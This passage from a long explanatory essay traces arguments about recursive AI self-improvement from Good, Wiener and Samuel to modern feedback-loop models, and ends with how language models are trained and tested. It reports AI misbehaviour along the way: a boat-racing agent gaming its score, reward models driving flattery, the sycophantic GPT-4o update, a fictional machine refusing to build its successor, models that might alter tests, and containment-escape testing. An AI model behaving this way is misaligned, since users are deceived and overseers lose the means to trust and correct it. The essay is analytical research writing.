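The later rounds depend most on a premise Good never stated, that the ability to design machines rises faster than the difficulty of designing better ones. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine takes 12 months to design its successor, and each machine is twice as good a designer as the one before. If each design is one and a half times as hard as the last, the rounds take 12 months, then 9, then just under 7, and any number of them would fit within four years. In practice, some other limit, such as the time needed to build the machines, would soon intervene. If each design is three times as hard as the last, the rounds take 12, 18 and 27 months. In this second case, all of Good's stated premises can still be true and the machines still improve, but there is no intelligence explosion.

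Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. If it did, machines might be merely very useful for retrieving information, translating, and writing music and poetry that seemed uninspired by the standards of gifted people. In a note, he suggested that a brain with too many neurons might have organisational problems it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can when they get too large. He preferred the explanation that people are not more intelligent because a larger head would make them top-heavy. Machines do not have that problem, and he thought it "odds on" that their intelligence had no ceiling.

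This addresses a worry about size, but not one about difficulty. According to an editor's note at the end of the same paper, some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. If designing a better mind is one of these problems, the process could be slow even if it had no upper limit.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers made the missing premise explicit. His *proportionality thesis* holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. An opponent can reply that returns diminish, so that a machine 10 per cent more intelligent produces a successor only 5 per cent better, and so on. Chalmers answered that even among people, small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, giving the example that Turing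 could design a computer while an average person would design nothing of importance.

Turing's example is weaker than it looks, because he was working on a problem that was ready to be solved and had help from other people's mathematics and engineering. His success shows that extra ability can produce very large gains at the right moment, but not that it keeps producing them after the easier discoveries are gone.

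Yudkowsky's reply, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), draws on evolution instead. Human brains are roughly four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and natural selection produced the change without itself improving. If each increase in intelligence had been much harder to achieve than the last, he argued, human evolution should have looked different. This is better evidence because it covers a long series of improvements. But the evolving brains were still far from any limit on what a mind can do, and AI engineers may meet different obstacles. Both replies make Good's premise more plausible without showing that it holds for machines that design machines.

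### The word "docile"

Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Whether people benefit depends on this condition. An intelligence explosion could happen without it, because a machine that was not docile could design better machines just as well.

The condition assumes that people will not know how to control the machine when they build it, since they will have to ask it. They can rely on its answer only if it is already docile. A modest amount of docility at the start might be enough to learn how to secure more, so the condition is not quite circular. But the teachers still have the hardest part, which is to produce that initial docility by training and recognise it from behaviour. A machine that gives the answers its teachers like may look the same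 as a docile one. The method would also have to work on later machines, which no person had designed.

Good wrote in 1959 that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He did not explain how to do this. In 1962 he answered the objection that machines cannot have motives by pointing out that homing missiles behave as if they had them. His example shows that a machine can pursue a target, but choosing the right target is a separate problem.

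Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good put the value of such a machine at perhaps a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, and added that "the sign is uncertain".

He was more confident about a problem from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. His solution was to let the machine improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This removes an obstacle to the explosion, but people lose the chance to compare the old machine with its replacement before switching.

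### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener (1960) was worried about machines much closer to those that already existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* rejected the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener's main example was checkers programs like Samuel's, which could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen. He concluded that the machines had escaped from the "completely effective control" of their makers. This is true in the sense that Samuel could not predict his program's moves, but he could still switch it off.

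Wiener's more careful argument was that people may understand a machine too slowly to control it. They may in principle be able to understand everything it does, but it may finish its task before they do. Their criticism then comes too late to prevent harm, just as a driver who reacts too slowly has already hit the wall. Being able to stop the machine does not solve this, because people also need to know when to stop it. Wiener compared their situation to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work well but he cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his body.

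Wiener also argued that a machine might pursue a goal its owners did not really want. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. A learning machine for nuclear war would be much worse. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, it might win on points and sacrifice the country. People who use a machine they cannot interrupt, he wrote, had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

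Wiener also doubted that anyone could have what Good was hoping for. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but he thought complete intelligence was incompatible with complete subservience. His evidence was that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. But those slaves had their own wishes before anyone enslaved them, and the comparison does not show whether a trained machine would have anything similar.

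Samuel, whose program Wiener had used as evidence, replied in *Science* in September 1960. In an extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, except when it occasionally malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* includes a version of the retort that names Wiener, and reproduces a 1960 newspaper report in which IBM's experts similarly reassured the public.

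Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than they seemed to. The danger in Wiener's bottle factory comes from a machine that has no will of its own and does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" also leave plenty of room for surprises, because a programmer can specify a rule without knowing everything that follows from it. Turing had already criticised the assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once, in 1950. Samuel's own program would have learned to lose its pieces if he had reversed one sign, even if nobody had intended that result.

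### What later learning systems did to these claims

Wiener has turned out to be right about goals. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a program that researchers trained to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for the game's score, expecting this to make it race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the course. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Samuel could fairly reply that the score came from people, but that did not prevent the program from pursuing it in a way they had not intended.

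Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that has not gone in is now true only in a very weak sense. DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and a method of learning. The strategies it found follow from those two things, but no person put those strategies in. The claim fits language models even less well, because they learn from more text than any developer could read, and there is no list of intentions "specified in advance" to compare with their behaviour. These results do not refute Samuel's separate claim that machines have no will.

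The evidence on speed is more mixed. AlphaGo Zero played 19 games a second in training, too fast for anyone to follow, so machines do outpace human judgment, as Wiener expected. But a lost game of Go harms nobody, and DeepMind could have stopped the training at any point. Wiener's warning was about actions that are both fast and irrevocable. The danger of a fast machine depends on what people have connected it to.

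Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. But Samuel also noted that people mainly used computers to store and process information. Wiener was writing about machines that learn their own strategies and act on them, so the fact that his fears had largely not come true by 1981 is weak evidence against him.

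### What arguments in words can settle

Good's argument makes an intelligence explosion a coherent possibility. Anyone who rejects it has to say which step fails, for instance by arguing that design gets harder too quickly. Arguments of this kind can also show, without experiments, that machines have to become good at design before they can speed up their own development, and that people need some way of making them docile before they can trust the machines' advice on control.

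Verbal arguments alone are a poor guide to how fast any of this would happen. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He weighed the large number of neurons in the brain against the speed of future electronic parts and the advantage of intelligent design over blind evolution. These factors are little help in estimating how long it takes to find a design that works. In 1962 he predicted the explosive development of science for 1978, "for what it is worth", and gave no reason for the date.

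Good also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many would be very short. He wanted a longer one, because it would give people a chance to adapt. In fact, useful learning systems appeared decades before anything that could be called ultraintelligent.

It is also hard to judge from these arguments how likely machines are to outrun their teachers. Each of Good's steps can be plausible while the whole argument remains doubtful. The step about repeated improvement depends on how much each gain in intelligence adds to a machine's ability to design and how quickly the remaining design problems get harder, and Good never estimated either rate.

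## Mathematical models of improvement that feeds on itself

Researchers have since written equations for the two rates that Good never estimated. The equations give exact conditions for a runaway process, but whether real AI development meets those conditions depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

### Gains that cause further gains

In the simplest model, each round's gain is the previous round's gain multiplied by a constant *R*, the feedback strength. If the first gain is *g* and *R* is below 1, the total gain approaches *g*/(1 − *R*) as the rounds continue.

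Suppose the first round brings a gain of 10 units:

| Feedback strength | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 65 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 100 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 33 | 159 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 36 | 260 | No limit |

At a strength of 0.5, the process has nearly stopped after ten rounds, while at 1.2 it has produced 13 times as much and is still speeding up. After only three rounds, though, the total is 27 at a strength of 0.9 and 33 at 1.1, and a modest measurement error could hide that difference.

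This model doesn't specify how long a round takes, so it could be a week or a year. It also keeps *R* constant, although the strength of real feedback probably changes as AI takes over more tasks and the easy improvements run out.

### The research growth equation

To work out what the feedback strength depends on, most modellers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general:

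d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>φ</sup> · *L*<sup>λ</sup>

In models of AI, *A* usually stands for *algorithmic efficiency*. If *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The left side, d*A*/d*t*, is the speed at which *A* rises over time *t*.

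*L* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort speeds up progress when people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects the next discovery. Better tools and knowledge make new discoveries easier, which raises φ. But researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, which leaves harder problems and lowers φ. If the two effects cancel out, φ is 0 and a fixed team adds the same amount to *A* every year. If φ is between 0 and 1, the team adds more each year, but the percentage growth of *A* still falls.

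A team of fixed size can therefore sustain constant percentage growth only if φ is at least 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, and that growth has stayed steady only because companies kept increasing their research effort. Sustaining Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, according to an estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers.

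AI researchers change the calculation. If each one needs half as much computing power, a company can run twice as many on the same chips, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>φ</sup> · *A*<sup>λ</sup> = *A*<sup>φ + λ</sup>

Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of *A*<sup>φ + λ − 1</sup>. If φ + λ is greater than 1, this rate rises as *A* grows. If the sum is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential, and if it is less than 1, the rate falls.

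Suppose φ and λ are both 0.6. Their sum is 1.2, and each doubling of *A* takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. If harder problems lower φ to 0.2, the sum is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before.

Mathematicians call it a *singularity* when a quantity reaches infinity in finite time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to reach one. Modellers who use such a curve mean that it may fit for a while, perhaps over a very large rise in ability, before something else stops the growth.

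When φ is below 1, the condition for acceleration can also be written as λ/(1 − φ) > 1. This ratio serves as the feedback strength. Its numerator is the gain from more research, and its denominator is the rate at which research gets harder. The ratio is 1.5 in the first example and 0.75 in the second. Researchers can also estimate it from historical data, because it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort if both have grown steadily.

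### Davidson's case for rapid acceleration

Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought argues in detail that this loop could keep accelerating. He and his colleagues focus on software, because better software lets a company run more AI researchers without waiting for new chips. The central example in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* is an AI company that has fully automated its research and engineering.

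A company whose AI matched the top human researchers would gain an enormous research staff at once. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Davidson's view that the number of top researchers behind the biggest advances may be only in the "double digits", whereas the company could run thousands or millions of copies of its AI. The copies would then make the software more efficient, so the same chips could run more copies.

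Ord points out that the 2026 model by Davidson and several economists needs no definition of intelligence, because it tracks only how cheaply AI can do research. The AIs doing the research never have to become smarter than people. Ord therefore considers the model something of a lower bound, since real AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

Diminishing returns work against this feedback. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson weigh the two by comparing recent software progress in several areas of computing with the growth in the number of human researchers behind it. This comparison gives the historical ratio from the research growth equation. In their model, AI progress accelerates if the software has improved faster than the research effort has grown.

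Genewein and colleagues give another reason why diminishing returns might not stop the process. The 18-fold increase in chip researchers took decades of training and recruitment, but a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work. They also estimate that *effective computing power*, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after a little over a year. They conclude that the increasing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly.

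This comparison is too favourable to AI, because AI research seems to use up extra effort much faster than chip research did. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI research effort has roughly tripled each year, which would produce an 18-fold increase in less than three years. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument covers only the thinking part of research. AI researchers would still have to run experiments.

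According to Transformer, one of Davidson's possible outcomes is a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year, while research based on interviews with AI researchers suggests that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. If the thousandfold figure refers to effective computing power, it is less extreme than it sounds, because Forethought estimates that an increase of that size has recently been worth about one full step in the GPT series.

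An earlier model of Davidson's gave a wider range. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* summarises his estimate of how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The median was 2.9 years, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

A weak point in the case is the value of very large numbers of copies. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. In the research growth equation, this would mean a low λ. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like, and his evidence comes from today's agents, which may work together less well than later ones.

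### Scarce computing power and unfinished automation

The research growth equation leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments and similar work. A million AI researchers would have to share this computing power. If every idea needs a large experiment, most of the researchers would wait in a queue, and improving them or adding more would help little.

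AI researchers might instead need fewer experiments if they chose them better. How many fewer depends on how far research skill can substitute for computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this substitution from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and their co-authors later called the findings inconclusive.

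80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a loop that could make chips less scarce, in which AI workers earn money that pays for more chips, which run more AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues add loops like this to their model and find that these can make acceleration possible even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. They expect these loops to be slower, though, because companies have to earn or raise the money and build the hardware.

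Tasks that AI cannot yet do have a similar effect. Suppose AI can take over 90 per cent of the work in a project and people must do the rest at their usual pace. If AI does its part 10 times as fast as people, the whole project goes about 5 times as fast. Doubling the AI's speed makes the project 31 per cent faster, and doubling it again adds only 18 per cent. The project cannot go more than 10 times as fast as it would with people alone until AI takes over some of the remaining work. The feedback therefore weakens as AI improves at tasks it can already do, and strengthens again when it learns a new one.

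Uneven progress can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI repeatedly halves the computing power that process needs, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25, but never below 50. Anyone who saw only the first drop might expect progress to continue for much longer than it does.

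*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests where such spurts are likely. Agents may improve prompts and scaffolds quickly because they can test new ones cheaply. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, is harder to improve because testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive.

Data could be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate mathematics problems and keep those whose answers it can check, which gives its successors good training material. This is much harder in fields without a reliable check. Genewein and colleagues add that improvement might stall or go wrong if developers cannot expand their evaluation methods as quickly as AI improves. The loop might therefore speed up progress in coding and mathematics while other abilities lag behind.

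### The time each round takes

The research growth equation also treats progress as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*.

He illustrates its importance with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. If the time keeps halving, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years. From then on, the doublings stop getting faster, and speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year.

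Ord proves that in a process made up of separate rounds, a singularity requires the time each round takes to shrink towards zero fast enough. If that time has a fixed minimum, larger gains per round cannot make up for it. He thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops, such as redesigning a scaffold, may take only seconds, but they improve a small part of the system and probably soon run out of improvements. Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades.

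Ord therefore considers it plausible that growth would speed up while AI took over the work, settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off. He does not find this reassuring, because if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and safety researchers and governments would have much less time to respond.

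The choice of equation also matters. In the power-law form that economists use, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that if progress is proportional to *A* log *A*, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. A post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, uses a far more pessimistic form, in which progress is proportional only to log *A*, so growth is barely faster than linear. The post compares designing machines to chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Its author finds the comparison very plausible but admits that nobody can be sure.

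Data from a limited period cannot show which form of equation is right, because equations that agree closely over that period can diverge later. Ord also warns that the choice of scale can change how growth appears. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

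Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines several of these limits in one model. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect:

*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of this benefit that survives testing, review, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose a small gain could raise research productivity by 3 per cent, but only half of that benefit survives, while harder problems lower productivity by 2 per cent. *R* is then 1.5/2, or 0.75, so the effect of the gain fades over later rounds.

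In this model, people can take part in the feedback loop without weakening it. χ can be high if they review AI's work quickly and well, and it can be low even in a fully automated laboratory if the results keep failing their tests.

Burtsev also separates the speed of progress from the strength of the feedback. A company that hires more people or buys more chips makes faster progress, but in his basic model this does not change *R*. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of a runaway loop. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before, but this too is weak evidence, because the company's spending on computing power has also grown quickly.

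Delay limits how fast even a runaway loop can grow. If *R* is 1.2 and an improvement takes half a year to benefit later research, an extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much effort the company puts in.

Burtsev compares scenarios that differ only in *a* to see how much the feedback could matter. Without feedback, AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, broad human-level ability) in 24 years, a figure he chose to match recent expert surveys. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, ability well beyond human level) follows much later.

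| Value of *a* | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

When *a* is 0.5, *R* never reaches 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. When *a* is 3, *R* rises only slightly above 1 and falls back before AI reaches AGI. Feedback can therefore speed up progress a great deal without causing an explosion. Burtsev stresses that these results are not forecasts, because no one has directly estimated *a* or how quickly research gets harder. He also assumed a ceiling on ability, so progress slows near the end of every scenario.

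His model implies that monitoring a single company can be misleading. Suppose two laboratories each have a feedback strength of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from each other's. Improvement at either would fade if it worked alone, but together they have a strength of 1.1, which is enough to sustain improvement. In Burtsev's scenario of open exchange between laboratories, the gap between AGI and ASI is 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories, even though the open ones put in 20 per cent less effort.

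### How strong is the loop now?

In a rough estimate from existing data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so sustaining that growth in efficiency has required tripling the effort annually. For AI to sustain it without more people or chips, each tripling of efficiency would have to make AI good enough at research to triple the effective research effort.

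They measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. For research effort to triple over those 7 points, each point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has added only about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents.

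The feedback strength would then be about 0.6, too low for self-sustaining acceleration. However, it appears to be increasing, and the authors do not rule out that it could soon pass the threshold. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Whitfill and Cunningham call the estimate a very loose first draft. They see several possible bottlenecks but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

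Naam is more sceptical, estimating from current data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his scale is comparable, this means a feedback strength of 0.1 to 0.2. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he thinks a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough, because automation does not remove diminishing returns. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI progress.

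Davidson could accept a low figure for today, because his argument is about what happens after full automation. The loop might have a strength of 0.6 while people still do much of the work, then rise above 1 when AI does all of it. The main disagreement is over how much the feedback would strengthen as AI takes over the remaining tasks.

### The number that matters most

Whitfill and Cunningham consider the link from better AI to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain. The 9 per cent figure is an estimate of part of this link, the effect on research effort, and it relies heavily on people's reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for one of its models. Even an accurate figure of this kind would measure how much AI helps now, not how much a slightly better AI would add.

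Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect another way, multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a number for the value of better AI relative to more AI. Old data put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. Using their other assumptions, even a company that spent its whole research budget on running AI would have a feedback strength between just under 1 and just under 2, so full automation could leave the loop on either side of the threshold. Spending on experiments would lower the feedback strength.

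The two methods are also hard to reconcile. The second gives 9 per cent only if companies already spend 30 to 60 per cent of their research budgets on running AI. The authors think companies probably still spend little on this compared with what they spend on people and experiments, but they found no public data.

The historical growth rates are uncertain too. Published estimates of algorithmic progress include 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at the largest scale and tenfold a year for all improvements combined. If the tenfold figure is right and the other assumptions hold, the threshold drops from 15 to about 7 per cent per point, and today's estimated 9 per cent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If research effort has grown faster than threefold a year, the threshold rises.

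Cunningham and colleagues suggest getting better measurements by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Ord wants governments to consider making AI companies report their generation times. The companies already have much of the relevant data, but they may not want competitors to see it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

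## How language models are taught, tested and revised today

The equations for self-improvement represent a whole development cycle as a single gain. At an AI company, that cycle includes several kinds of training, a set of tests and a decision about whether to release the model. Developers have published enough about these steps to compare them with Turing's plan and to see where models now do the work he assigned to the teacher.

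### Learning from text and examples

Developers start with pre-training. They split a huge collection of text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and have a neural network predict each token from the ones before it. The text already contains the answers, so people don't have to supply them. The training program adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. A common measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after "The capital of France is", the error is about 1.6. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.1.

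The resulting model continues text well but is a poor assistant. Given an exam question, it may produce more exam questions, since these often follow one another in its training text. Developers correct this in *post-training*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual process as fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with scores from several sources. During fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict text, but from chosen examples of good answers.

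Turing imagined a small program and a teacher who would educate it for about as long as it takes to educate a child. The program that trains a language model is short compared with what the model learns. But no teacher follows the model's progress to choose what it should learn next, and the model needs far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions gives developers something like the symbolic language that Turing wanted to use for teaching. They can then change the model's behaviour by adding a sentence to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. Turing's machine would have stored such a lesson, but a sentence in the system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends when the developer deletes it.

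### A formula for preferences

It is hard to write a rule for what makes a good letter of condolence, but most people can say which of two letters is better. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. They use these choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

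P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A scores 1 point more than B, it is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73 per cent, and if A scores 2 points more, it is 1/(1 + 0.14), or about 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings predict results in much the same way.

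Suppose a person preferred answer A to answer B, but the reward model scores B 2 points higher. The model therefore assigns the person's choice a probability of only 12 per cent. Its error is large (2.1 on the logarithmic measure), so training raises A's score and lowers B's. If the model had scored A 2 points higher, the error would have been 0.1 and training would hardly have changed the scores. After training on many such comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

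The language model then writes answers to a request, the reward model scores them in place of people, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The teaching program that Turing planned in 1948 would have had a similar job, but he could have read its policies because he would have written them. A reward model's policy is spread over millions or billions of weights, so the reward model is as hard for developers to understand as the language model it helps train.

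### How a rising score can come with worse answers

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and people can judge only what they notice. Training makes any high-scoring behaviour more common, whatever the reason for the score. *Over-optimisation* is when further training raises the reward model's score but worsens the quality the score was supposed to measure.

Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty from the score when the model moves away from its earlier behaviour. A number β (beta) sets the penalty's strength. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of giving answer A instead of B by exp((*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/β), where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the answers' scores before the penalty. When β is small, small differences in score therefore have large effects.

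Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, and the model starts by giving each half the time. By the preference formula, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points more. If β is 1, the trained model flatters 55 per cent of the time, matching people's preferences. If β is 0.1, it flatters 88 per cent of the time, and if β is 0.05, 98 per cent. A small β also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. At a β of 0.1, an answer overrated by half a point becomes almost 150 times as likely, relative to the alternative, as it should be.

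Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The experiment does not show how soon the decline would begin with real people, whose judgments are less consistent than a network's.

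### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a reward model. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and the result serves as the reward. This is similar to Samuel's work on checkers, where the rules of the game decided who had won. It also has the weakness that Turing pointed out, because the program marks a solution several pages long only as right or wrong, and the training method has to divide the credit among all the steps.

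The Chinese developer DeepSeek described a complete development cycle of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its engineers trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for a required format, without first showing it demonstrations. They avoided a learned reward model because they feared reward hacking. R1-Zero's score on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

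The cause was fairly clear, since nothing in the reward had favoured readable text. For the next version, R1, the engineers first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, accepting a slight loss in performance. This is the kind of directed "mutation" Turing hoped for. It helped that anyone who read the output could see the fault.

### Models as teachers and examiners

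Models now do part of the work at every stage of this cycle. They write training examples, a practice OpenAI mentions in its description of fine-tuning. DeepSeek used R1 to help assemble about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. This improved the smaller models' reasoning without the expense of repeating R1's reinforcement learning.

Language models also grade answers. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices train the reward model in place of human choices about which answer is less harmful. This is closer to Turing's idea of teaching in language than ordinary ratings are, because one written principle can govern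 many thousands of judgments. People still have to check whether the model applies the principles as intended.

Models also generate tests, especially for *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail. OpenAI used automated attackers to look for requests that would get past the refusals of GPT-6 Astra, its main model from September 2026. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its closed training environments, to find out whether the containment would hold against models of that ability.

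Even diagnosing failed experiments is becoming a task for models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) on an OpenAI test in which a model must use the code and logs of failed research experiments to identify the cause. The test measures ability, so a good score would not prove that researchers rely on models for this in their daily work.

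Turing's plan kept the experimenter separate from the pupil. Today the teacher, examiner and pupil may be versions of the same model, with the same blind spots, and a later model can inherit faults from examples written by an earlier one. OpenAI also warns, in a system card quoted by thezvi, that a model could deliberately alter test results or produce unsuitable training data, and that this could look like ordinary work.

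### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

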